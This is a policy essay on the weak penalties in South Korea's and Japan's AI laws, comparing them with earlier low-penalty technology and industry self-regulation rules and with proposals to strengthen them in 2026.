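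Suppose an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, and the hospital learns that the developer let its product team assess the model's risks, although the Korean guidelines call for independent assessors. The guidelines do not bind the court, but the hospital could cite them as evidence of what a careful developer does. The developer would then want to show that its method was as good.

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution breaches the duty of reasonable care if the precaution costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Korean and Japanese courts don't have to use this formula, but it illustrates when a developer might be negligent. If a $1 million test would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion accident, it would prevent $10 million in expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent under this formula.

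A developer that cares only about money would calculate differently. If it expects victims to have a 5 percent chance of winning full damages after such an accident, skipping the test adds only $500,000 to its expected costs, which is half the price of the test. That $500,000 is still 250 times the $2,000 in compliance spending that a 10 percent chance of the Korean fine would justify. The courts would therefore give the developer a much stronger incentive than the fine would, but it could still be too weak to make the developer run the test.

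Victims have several reasons to doubt they would win in court. The hospital would have to prove that an independent assessment would have found the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it. Article 32 filings are not public, and neither country gives claimants the broad access to an opponent's documents that American courts do. A developer could also cite the government's statement in January 2026 that it believed Article 32 covered no existing model. Japan's guidelines are so flexible that it would be hard to show that a particular company fell short of them.

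Guidelines can also protect a developer. If an accident happened even though the developer had followed every recommended step, it could use the same guidelines to argue that it had been careful. This gives companies a reason to follow guidelines even when nobody enforces them. But it rewards them for doing what the guidelines recommend, which may be too little for a dangerous model.

The Digital Agency's guideline warns officials who run AI services that they are more likely to be liable if they fail to act once they know, or could objectively have known, that a system is infringing someone's rights. The same reasoning, applied to developers, would make it riskier for them to ignore an incident report. It could also discourage them from looking for problems, although a court might decide that they should have known about those problems.

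Korean legal scholars are still working out how these laws fit into private law. The paper *최근 인공지능법제의 사법(私法)상 함의* examines how AI legislation will affect civil law and how it should. The AI Basic Act has been in force for less than eleven months, and a lawsuit over a serious accident would usually take longer than that to reach judgment.

### Directors' duties and false statements

In Japan, guidance could also affect directors' personal liability. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for breaching their duty of care to it, so the law firm Clifford Chance expects compliance with the guidelines to help directors after an AI incident.

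This is a law firm's prediction, and it applies better to Japanese companies that use AI than to American ones that develop it. The directors of a company incorporated in the United States owe duties under American law. Directors of a Japanese subsidiary are subject to Japanese law, but they probably don't decide how the parent company tests its models. If the parent owns the whole subsidiary, it is the only shareholder that could sue them on the subsidiary's behalf. Outsiders can sue directors under Japanese company law, but they have to prove bad faith or gross negligence.

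These laws are more likely to affect a frontier developer indirectly. The directors of a Japanese bank might ask for test results before using a foreign model, so they could defend their decision later. If enough large customers asked for the same evidence, the developer might produce it for everyone.

A developer's own statements are a more direct route to liability, because even a voluntary promise can be deceptive. If a company falsely says it tested a model for a dangerous ability, customers may have a claim under consumer law or for breach of contract. Authorities can also act, as Alabama did when it subpoenaed OpenAI under a law against deceptive trade practices. California's SB 53 itself penalises misleading statements about compliance, whereas claimants in Japan and South Korea would have to rely mainly on more general laws.

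Investors could claim the largest sums. In the United States, they generally have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. If a $500 billion developer lost 1 percent of its value this way, its investors would lose $5 billion, 250,000 times the maximum Korean fine. But the value might not fall until an accident revealed that the company had skipped a test, and investors would still have to show how much of the loss came from the false statement rather than the accident.

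These rules apply most clearly to statements of fact, such as "We tested this model before release." "We will pause if the risk becomes too great" is a promise about the future, and a company can usually defend itself by showing that it meant the promise at the time and changed its policy openly. Liability for false statements is therefore better at stopping companies from lying about their tests than at making them keep a promise to delay a model.

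The Korean and Japanese laws could strengthen this route by getting developers to make specific public statements, but neither law requires such statements about frontier safety. The declaration in Japan's purchasing checklist may be more useful, because a bidder makes it to a customer that could sue. It would be even more useful if the government asked bidders which dangerous capabilities the developer had tested for and what it had found, instead of whether they act on a set of general principles.

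## What earlier technology laws with weak penalties achieved

It is too early to measure the long-term results of the Korean and Japanese AI laws, but governments have tried weak rules on technology companies before. New York City's law on hiring software, American data breach laws, Britain's code for connected devices, the EU's code on disinformation and Japan's platform law have been in use long enough to show how companies responded. In most of these cases, legislators later added heavier penalties. Two studies of companies outside the technology industry that promised to police themselves help explain the results.

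### Hiring audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. Every year, they must have an independent auditor check whether the software favours people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the software. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted a year could cost up to $547,500, about 27 times South Korea's maximum AI fine.

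*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what applicants could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in the city. The researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion that people reached another way. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the software meets this test. If an employer has posted nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it doesn't use such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23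 said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers published were probably the flattering ones. An audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups, and American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many tools fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has good reason to hide a bad result, because it could help someone win a discrimination case that would cost far more than the city's fine.

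The law changed at least one employer's practice. The company used hiring software elsewhere but told the researchers it had stopped using it for New York jobs to comply with the law. This meant the company did not have to audit the software, and it may not have made the software any fairer.

More audits appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports by early November 2024, but they searched differently, so the two counts don't show how fast compliance grew.

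The city did little to find violations. It relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know what software an employer uses or how much it affects the hiring decision. In a December 2025 audit, New York's state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. A larger fine would have made little difference in those cases, because the department didn't notice the problems.

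The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. Stricter rules have come from the states. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) reports that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required notice. New York's law requires employers to measure bias but doesn't limit how biased the software can be.

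### Telling people about data breaches

American data breach laws require companies to tell people when their personal information is lost or stolen. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such a law. The maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas, $25,000 in Connecticut and Idaho, and $500,000 in Florida. Many other states set no maximum, and some let victims sue.

The states passed their laws in different years, which allowed Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft*, to estimate the effect. They used the identity thefts that victims had reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, divided into six-month periods. Fifty states and 16 periods gave them 800 observations. In simplified form, their model was:

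**Identity theft = state level + period level + effect of a law in force + other factors**

The model accounts for lasting differences between states and for changes over time that affected the whole country. It estimates whether identity theft fell in states that had passed a law, compared with states that had not yet passed one.

Romanosky and colleagues estimated the reduction in identity theft that breaches cause at 5.7 percent in a working version of the paper and 6.1 percent in the published version. If breaches caused 35 percent of all identity theft, the highest share they cite, a 6.1 percent reduction would lower the total by only about 2 percent.

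The estimate is also somewhat fragile. An early draft, quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft*, found no statistically significant effect. A version with data up to 2007, described by the security expert Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, found an average reduction of just 2 percent. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) still calls the question of whether these laws work "far from settled".

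However, this method could also underestimate the effect. A company has to follow the law of the state where each affected customer lives. If a national retailer improved its security because of California's law, its customers in states without a law would benefit too. Identity theft would then fall in both groups of states, and the comparison would miss that part of the improvement. Researchers would have the same problem if they compared AI safety in South Korea and in a country that uses the same models but has no AI law.

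The number of reported breaches was not a reliable measure of the laws' effect, because the laws made companies report breaches they would previously have kept quiet. The number of known breaches rose after states passed their laws. A rise in reported AI incidents after a new law would be just as hard to interpret.

Breach laws can work in two ways. People who receive a notice can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and companies can improve their security to avoid having to send one. The estimate combines both effects. Only the second would help much with frontier AI, since an ordinary person can do little after learning that a developer lost control of a model.

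Disclosing a breach can be expensive even without a fine. Romanosky and colleagues cite research in which companies' share prices fell by 0.6 percent on the day they disclosed a privacy breach, although the fall was short-lived. A fall of that size would take $3 billion off the value of a developer worth $500 billion. Such a loss gives companies a reason to prevent breaches, but also to hide the ones that happen, so the penalty for failing to disclose still matters.

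All 50 US states now have a data breach notification law, and some have added other sanctions. Since 2020, California has let consumers claim at least $100 each for certain breaches caused by poor security, without proving a financial loss. The EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, gives companies 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach and allows fines of up to 2 percent of worldwide turnover for failing to do so. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work* argues that researchers should stop treating breach laws as identical, because they differ in who can enforce them and whether companies must also notify a regulator.

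### Security contacts for connected devices

In October 2018, the British government published a voluntary code of practice for connected devices such as cameras, speakers and door locks. One of its 13 guidelines was that manufacturers should give security researchers a way to report flaws. In 2022, Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which made this a legal duty from April 2024. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

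Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, report how many manufacturers of popular devices around the world had a public way to report flaws:

| Year | Share of manufacturers (percent) | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7 | Britain published the voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3 | |
| 2020 | 18.9 | The British government announced that it would legislate |
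| 2021 | 21.6 | |
| 2022 | 27.1 | Parliament passed the act |
| 2023 | 24.0 | The researchers greatly expanded their list of manufacturers |
| 2024 | 35.6 | The act's duties took effect |
| 2025 | 40.5 | |

The share of manufacturers that gave researchers a way to contact them nearly tripled between 2018 and 2022, before any manufacturer had to comply with the British act. The code may have contributed, but so may the announcement that a law was coming and the similar rules that other countries were developing. In 2022, almost three-quarters of manufacturers still provided no way to contact them.

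The act's effect is hard to see in these figures. The share rose by almost 12 percentage points in the year the duties took effect, but a forecast based on the trend up to 2022 had put the 2025 share at slightly below 40 percent, almost exactly the actual figure. This comparison may understate the act's effect, because the expanded list lowered the share in 2023.

The details of the policies are better evidence. The act requires manufacturers to tell researchers how to report a flaw and when to expect a reply and updates. The share that did both more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and reached 27.7 percent in 2025. Some of the new policies name the British act, and some companies put theirs in the legal section of their website, where few researchers would look. The act almost certainly caused at least some of these changes.

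A policy doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the reports. Panesar and colleagues think that the barbecue manufacturer Weber adopted its policy because of legislation such as the British act. According to the platform that handles its reports, Weber met recommended response times in only 33 percent of cases. Some flaws take a long time to fix, so the figure doesn't prove neglect, but it shows how a company can meet a law's formal requirements without dealing with problems quickly.

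Retailers must also check that the devices they sell comply. In a small sample of popular devices in 2025, 86 percent of the manufacturers that British shops stocked had a policy, up from 73 percent a year earlier. In American shops, the figure rose from 45 to 78 percent, although the United States had no comparable national law. Large manufacturers sell in many countries and usually have one reporting page for all of them, so American customers may have benefited from the British act. Both increases are approximate because the researchers changed how many manufacturers they sampled from each shop.

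Publicity may have helped too. In 2024, Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call* found that 28 percent of 75 device makers had no easy-to-find security contact. In 2025, Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* put the figure at 13 percent. The survey can't separate its own effect from that of new laws, but a company can add a contact within a few hours of being told it is missing.

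The next step is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from December 2027. It covers nearly all connected hardware and software, and manufacturers that don't comply could face fines or have to withdraw their products from the EU market.

### Rules for large platforms

The EU's code on disinformation and Japan's platform law covered far fewer companies, including some that now build frontier models. Facebook, Google and Twitter signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, and Microsoft joined in 2019. They promised, among other things, to close fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent, but the code set no penalty for breaking these promises.

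The companies reported on their own progress. European media regulators examined the reports in 2020 and found that they contained too little data on individual countries to check many of the claims. The European Commission also reviewed the code that year and found that companies applied it unevenly and that it lacked common measures of success. In 2022, the signatories agreed to a stricter version with 44 commitments, 128 specific measures and a shared format for reports.

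Better metrics made weak reports easier to spot, but companies did not have to improve them. In early 2023, the European Commission criticised Twitter for supplying little data and no information on its work with fact-checkers. Twitter left the EU's disinformation code that May, and the Commission could not make it stay.

The Digital Services Act, which followed a few months later, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In July 2025, the code became a code of conduct under the act. Companies can still choose whether to sign, but independent auditors now check whether they keep the commitments they accept.

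Some companies responded by accepting fewer commitments. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos, and that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the code became part of the act. This suggests that companies may sign ambitious promises partly because nobody can enforce them. X, formerly Twitter, had left the code but still had to obey the act. In December 2025, the Commission fined it €120 million for misleading users with its verification badges and breaking transparency rules on advertising and data for researchers. The fine showed that leaving a voluntary code no longer protected a company from Commission penalties, although the violations did not directly concern disinformation.

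Japan's 2020 law on digital platforms requires companies the government designates, including Amazon, Apple and Google, to explain their terms to the businesses that sell through them, give notice of changes and submit an annual report on how they handle complaints. The economy ministry hears from these sellers and publishes a review of each platform. If a company breaks its disclosure duties, the ministry can issue a public recommendation and then an order. The fine for ignoring the order is at most 1 million yen (about $6,300), less than a third of the Korean AI act's maximum.

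The reviews let small app developers and sellers tell the government about problems such as unexplained rejections and closed accounts. The ministry could then ask the platform about the same problem a year later. But the law was about transparency, so Apple could comply by explaining its commission more clearly without reducing it, and could keep banning other app stores from iPhones.

Japan's parliament passed a much tougher law for smartphones in June 2024. It prohibits Apple and Google from blocking competing app stores and payment systems. Violators face a surcharge of 20 percent of the relevant sales in Japan, or 30 percent for repeat violations. In December 2025, as the law took full effect, Apple announced that it would allow other app stores on iPhones in Japan.

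Apple opened iPhones to other app stores in the EU in March 2024 because a European law required it. It then had much of the technology it needed to do the same in Japan, but it did not do so until Japan's smartphone law required it. This is strong evidence that the Japanese law caused the change there, and that a global company will sometimes limit an expensive concession to the countries that demand it.

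### When companies police themselves

The chemical industry provides one of the clearest tests of promises without penalties. In 1989, five years after a gas leak from a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main American trade association created the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution, for example, but set no targets for how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for poor performance.

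In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies using public data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies, 130 of which were members in 1990. They weighted chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that amount.

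Members of the programme did not improve faster than other companies, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. This negative effect was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that the programme made members worse. They also found no sign that it made members better. Companies with higher emissions than similar competitors were more likely to be members, perhaps because the programme's reputation protected them.

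Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look much better. After 1990, companies outside the programme began to improve faster, while members continued at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. Members may also have done the easier work earlier, which would make further reductions harder.

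Public information about pollution may still have had an effect. The data behind these results came from a federal law that required facilities to publish how much of each chemical they released. Romanosky and colleagues cite research in which the companies whose share prices fell most after such disclosures later reduced their emissions the most. Responsible Care mainly gave companies guidance on managing pollution, rather than informing the public how much each company polluted.

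King and Lenox contrast the programme with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which another researcher credited with making accidents less likely. Both had an industry body that set standards, but the nuclear body could pass its findings to the federal regulator. It did so twice, and one of those times the regulator shut down a plant.

The chemical association later added outside certification to Responsible Care, which had none before 2002. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme. He also argues that the more effective programmes have impartial checks and face some outside threat, from the government or campaign groups.

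Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American facilities that had reported their own environmental violations to the government and committed to auditing themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

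The finding about threats may partly reflect which companies volunteer, since a company that makes a promise only when a regulator threatens it was probably less committed from the start. The finding about surveillance matters more for South Korea, because the ministry paused investigations as well as fines during the grace period. If the ministry had suspended only the fines and checked on companies regularly, conditions would have been closer to those in which Short and Toffel found that promises worked.

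### Comparing the conditions

The table compares the five technology rules and Responsible Care.

| Rule | Could outsiders see a violation? | Was the duty specific? | Was a stronger sanction credible? | Companies covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audits | Rarely, because employers judged whether the law applied | The audit was, but the scope was not | No, because the city rarely found problems | Any employer in the city with such software | 18 of 391 employers had a public audit |
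| US breach notices | Often only after someone misused the data | Fairly | Yes, through lawsuits in some states | Most companies that hold personal data | About 6 percent less breach-related identity theft |
| UK device security | Yes, on the manufacturer's website | Yes | Yes, once the government planned a law | Hundreds of manufacturers | Share with a contact rose from 10 to 41 percent |
| EU disinformation code | Only with the platforms' own data | Mostly not before 2022 | Not until the Digital Services Act | A few large platforms and some smaller groups | Incomplete reports, and Twitter left |
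| Japan's platform law | Partly, by the businesses that used the platform | Yes for disclosure, but not for fees or access | Yes, under competition law | A few large platforms | More explanations, but Apple kept its ban on other app stores |
| Responsible Care | Emissions were public, but compliance with the codes was not | No | No | 130 to 160 companies | No faster improvement than non-members |

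Specific duties seem to matter most. Manufacturers added reply times to their policies when an act specifically required it, while members of Responsible Care could choose almost any goal. A specific duty also makes violations easier to see. But it has to cover the right conduct, because Japan's platforms could follow precise disclosure rules and keep the practices that developers disliked.

Making a company's conduct public works only if someone with influence over the company cares about it, such as a retailer that could face a penalty for stocking the product. Anyone could check device manufacturers' websites, just as anyone could look up the emissions of every large chemical plant, yet more than half of the manufacturers still had no security contact in 2025.

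A credible sanction appears to help most when compliance is expensive. Many companies added a security contact, which costs little, while the British code was still voluntary. Opening the iPhone to other app stores threatened an important source of Apple's revenue, and Apple did so in Japan only when a law with heavy surcharges required it. The effect of the surcharges is hard to separate from the other conditions, though, because the smartphone law was also much more specific than the platform law.

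Compliance is easier to monitor when a law covers few companies, but each company then has more bargaining power. New York's department could not have inspected every employer, and some device sellers have no website or even a brand name. A regulator can keep track of five or six platforms much more easily, but if one of them refuses to cooperate, as Twitter did, the rule no longer covers a large part of the market.

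Six cases are too few to estimate how much each condition contributes, and the quality of the evidence varies. The estimates for breach laws and Responsible Care come from comparisons with states or companies that the rule did not cover. The device figures show a trend without a control group, and the disinformation code and Japan's platform law have no comparable numbers.

### How well the cases fit frontier developers

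New York's hiring law has the most direct lesson for South Korea. New York employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and South Korean developers likewise decide whether Article 32 covers their models, so a missing filing doesn't show that a developer broke the law. The ministry could solve part of this problem by requiring every large developer to state whether it considers each new model covered, and why.

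The size of the market is less of a problem in South Korea. New York's department had to deal with employers in every industry, whereas the Korean ministry could write to each frontier developer individually. Ten such letters would cost less than studying a single model, so the number of companies would not be a good reason not to send them.

Britain's device rules are a good guide to duties that a developer can meet with a web page or a named contact, such as appointing a domestic representative or publishing an address for reporting flaws in a model. We can learn little from them about requirements to test for dangerous capabilities, because nobody can check those tests by looking at a website.

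Data breach notification laws are the closest precedent for AI incident reporting requirements. They suggest that mandatory disclosure can modestly reduce harm even where fines are low. But a company that hides a data breach risks being exposed by customers, banks or criminals. Outsiders are less likely to discover an AI incident, so an incident reporting law would depend more on inspections or on employees who report violations.

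The two platform rules offer the best evidence on how very large technology companies behave, and some of these companies also develop frontier AI. Google gave up its fact-checking commitments before auditors could check them, much as AI developers weakened their promises to pause. Apple's app stores show that a company may limit a change to one country even when it has already built the technology. This should make the South Korean and Japanese governments cautious about relying on European rules to protect their users.

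However, some safety measures are harder to divide by country than Apple's app stores were. If a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model or protects its weights better, customers everywhere benefit unless the company maintains a less safe version for some of them. It can much more easily provide incident reports, labels and access for outside testers only in particular countries. Korea and Japan are therefore more likely to need their own laws to secure those measures.

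Responsible Care is in some respects a good comparison for AI developers' shared promises, since both followed public alarm, let companies set their own targets and relied heavily on self-assessment. The nuclear industry was a more favourable setting for self-regulation than AI, because regulation limited competition between power companies and an inspector could close a plant.

South Korea could copy one part of the nuclear system without raising its fines. An industry body or outside auditor could examine developers' tests and be required to tell the ministry about serious problems. This would work only if the ministry investigated those problems and was willing to suspend a service. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that regular inspections could help even if the ministry rarely threatened developers, but the facilities they studied operated under environmental laws with an established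 enforcement system. South Korea has not yet built a comparable enforcement record under its AI act.

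## Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones or take their place

Most of the weak technology rules in the earlier cases eventually gained heavier penalties or gave way to stricter laws. The weak rules may have helped bring about the stricter ones, or delayed them by making the problem look solved. Weak AI laws could have either effect.

### How a weak law could prepare the way

A weak law is easier to pass than a strict one. South Korea's National Assembly adopted the AI Basic Act by 260 to 1, with three abstentions, according to a photo caption in 이's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (2026). Larger fines would probably have met more resistance.

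Once a weak law exists, the government has an office that deals with AI, staff who know the companies, and definitions that courts and lawyers have begun to use. Legislators can then raise a fine by changing a number in an existing article, while the sponsors of a new law first have to settle whom it covers and who enforces it. The weak law may also produce evidence that it is failing. The AI Promotion Act gave Japan's officials a reason to ask companies to cooperate, so they could tell the working group reviewing the act that some had refused.

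Companies that already take precautions may also want their competitors to pay for the same ones. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article by the economist Thomas Lyon in the magazine *Regulation*, gives an example from the chemical industry. In 1987, the Montreal Protocol called for a 50 percent cut in the production of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. After new evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont, the largest producer, volunteered to stop making them by 1999. In 1990, governments amended the protocol to end production by 2000.

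Many people credited DuPont's decision with bringing about the tighter rule. The decision showed governments that replacing CFCs was affordable, and it was more convincing than lobbying because DuPont was risking its own money. DuPont also led the market in alternatives, so it gained the most when everyone else had to switch. A developer with good safety tests could similarly gain from a law that made its competitors run them.

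### Regulating yourself just enough

The opposite view is that companies offer a little safety to avoid having to provide a lot. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned this idea into an economic model. Their subject was pollution, but a simplified version works for AI safety:

1. Companies decide how much safety to provide voluntarily.
2. The public decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money.
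3. If the public campaigns, politicians set a legal minimum. If it doesn't, the voluntary level stands.

The public campaigns only if the improvement is worth the effort:

**Campaign if M − V > K**

M is the level of safety a law would require, V is the level companies already provide, and K is what the public must give up to get the law passed, measured in the same units. Suppose M is 80 and K is 30. Companies can prevent the law by providing 50, because the public would then gain only 30 from a campaign and give up 30 to run it. The companies avoid the remaining 30 units of safety work and the expense of fighting the law. If campaigning became easier and K fell to 10, they would have to provide 70. If K were 80 or more, they could prevent the law without providing any safety.

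The model predicts that companies do more when the threat of regulation grows. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with American data on toxic emissions, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat. Companies reduced their emissions more where membership had increased. This result is consistent with the earlier finding that the Responsible Care programme did not make its members improve faster, because a company can respond to a political threat whether or not it joins a programme.

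This kind of substitution doesn't necessarily hurt the public. In the example, people get 50 units of safety without a campaign. A campaign would raise that to 80, but the burden of campaigning would offset the 30-unit gain, leaving them no better off. Lyon adds that people can still campaign later if the companies' efforts prove inadequate, and may be able to build on those efforts to get a stricter law.

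That reassurance is weaker for frontier AI. It depends on the public knowing V, and outsiders can see a safety framework much more easily than they can see how well a company protects its model weights. If people believe V is 50 when it is really 20, they will not campaign for a law worth having. Companies can also lower V once the political pressure has passed, as four leading developers did when they weakened their promises to pause. Campaigning later also does little good if a catastrophe happens first.

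A weak statute could affect this calculation in either direction. It could lower K by creating an office and a set of definitions, and so force companies to do more. It could also make V look higher than it is, because people may assume that a company subject to a safety law must be safe. The two views disagree largely about which effect is bigger.

There is experimental evidence for the second effect. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The experiments were about company programmes, so they can't show whether a weak law reassures people as much. But they suggest that the White House accord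 of September 2026 would have been more reassuring if Amazon and Microsoft had signed it.

However, a weak measure can also result from the defeat of a stricter one. President Bill Clinton's administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993 and dropped them by June because of political resistance. Its climate plan later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes, which came too late to have caused the taxes' defeat. Lyon argues that such programmes can still do damage, because an industry that expects a mild alternative has more reason to fight the strict proposal.

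### From company policies to legal duties

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a voluntary practice becoming a legal duty. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in 2023, and 16 companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish their own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models followed in July 2025, and California's SB 53 followed that September. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

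| What companies had promised | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Publish the thresholds and how the company assesses them | Define levels of risk and criteria for accepting them |
| Protect model weights | Describe the protections and follow the description | Meet a security goal that covers outside attackers and insiders |
| Let outsiders test models | Describe how the company uses outside assessors | Use independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
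| Publish the framework | Publish it, with limited redactions | Send it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
| Hold back a model whose risk is too great | No such rule, unless the company's framework contains one | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable under the company's criteria |

New York's RAISE Act follows California's list closely. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this rule.

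The two American laws therefore adopted the companies' least burdensome promises and left out the most burdensome one. The EU's code keeps a version of that promise but lets each company write the criteria. Both American laws also added requirements that companies had not generally promised to meet, such as deadlines for reporting incidents to the state.

Voluntary frameworks appear to have shaped later law. Legislators could require companies to publish a kind of document that already existed, which made the duty easier to draft and harder to call impossible. But the frameworks may also have limited what legislators asked for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, and the law he signed a year later mostly required what the leading companies were already doing. It's unclear whether a stricter law would have passed if those companies hadn't had frameworks to point to.

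South Korea's and Japan's acts played no visible part in this. The EU adopted its AI Act before either country passed its own, and California's compute threshold comes from an earlier American rule. The precedent also involves company policy becoming law, and it may be harder or easier to move from a weak law to a strict one within the same country.

### South Korea revises its act

South Korea began to revise its act about two months after it took effect. At the end of March 2026, the science ministry set up a study group of about 50 people, with sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. The sections met separately and then tried to reconcile their views.

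In September a smaller group began drafting clauses from the discussions. It included the heads of the study group's sections, because officials thought the minutes did not fully convey what people had meant. According to 이, the agency running the work was considering two or more versions of a clause where opinions differed sharply. The drafters were also looking at AI agents, robots and the bills already before the National Assembly. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the fourth quarter, after consulting other agencies.

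The Assembly had plenty of bills to consider. Its members introduced nine between June 22 and August 3, and 안 describes what most of them would do:

| Sponsor | Main change | Likely effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won | Let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety | Stricter |
| Kim Hyun | Make companies set limits on what AI agents may do and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems | Stricter |
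| Chae Hyun-il | Require security reviews and access controls when public bodies use AI | Stricter for their suppliers |
| Jeon Jong-deok | Treat AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact | Stricter |
| Lee Hoon-ki | State that companies may train AI on data that is not personal | Looser |
| Kim Woo-young | Drop the label for simple edits such as colour correction | Looser |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Give developers and operators separate labelling duties | Clearer, with new work for developers |

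Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups that the government must protect from AI harms.

Kim Sung-won's bill matters most for frontier developers. Under Article 32, a developer largely decides for itself whether its model is covered. If the state made that decision, a developer could no longer avoid filing by concluding that its model's potential impact was too small. The sponsors justified the bill by saying that powerful new models had made threats to national security real.

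None of the nine bills is reported to raise the 30 million won cap on fines. Lee's call for higher penalties came from a think tank, not a legislator. A designated developer that ignored its duties might therefore face only the existing fine, unless the final text adds a sanction.

On November 6, the presidential AI strategy committee set principles for all future AI legislation. Under these principles, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and national security are exceptions because the act does not cover them. The committee wanted AI legislation to be more orderly because legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years.

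The decision partly supports the view that a weak law is a foundation for stronger ones, since the Basic Act is now the default place for new rules. But the committee also thinks rules for companies should clarify existing standards instead of adding duties. It makes an exception if AI misuse creates a real danger to people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and existing laws can't deal with it. Under that exception, South Korea could legislate quickly, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

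### Japan considers penalties

Japan has moved further toward penalties than South Korea. Eighteen months after parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, a government panel set out a draft bill with penalties for providers of advanced AI. The act contributed to this by requiring a review of its own operation and giving the Cabinet Office the task of asking companies questions.

The act could also be seen as a detour. If the new bill passes in 2027, Japan will have binding duties about three years after officials first proposed them. The act probably did not cause that delay, since support for strict rules had weakened and the government had dropped its 2024 proposals for rules on large models before it wrote the act. Once the act passed, though, the government could say it had an AI law.

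### The Senate on the day of the accord

The best evidence for the substitution view comes from the United States. On September 29, 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill on frontier AI by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) calls the bill the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

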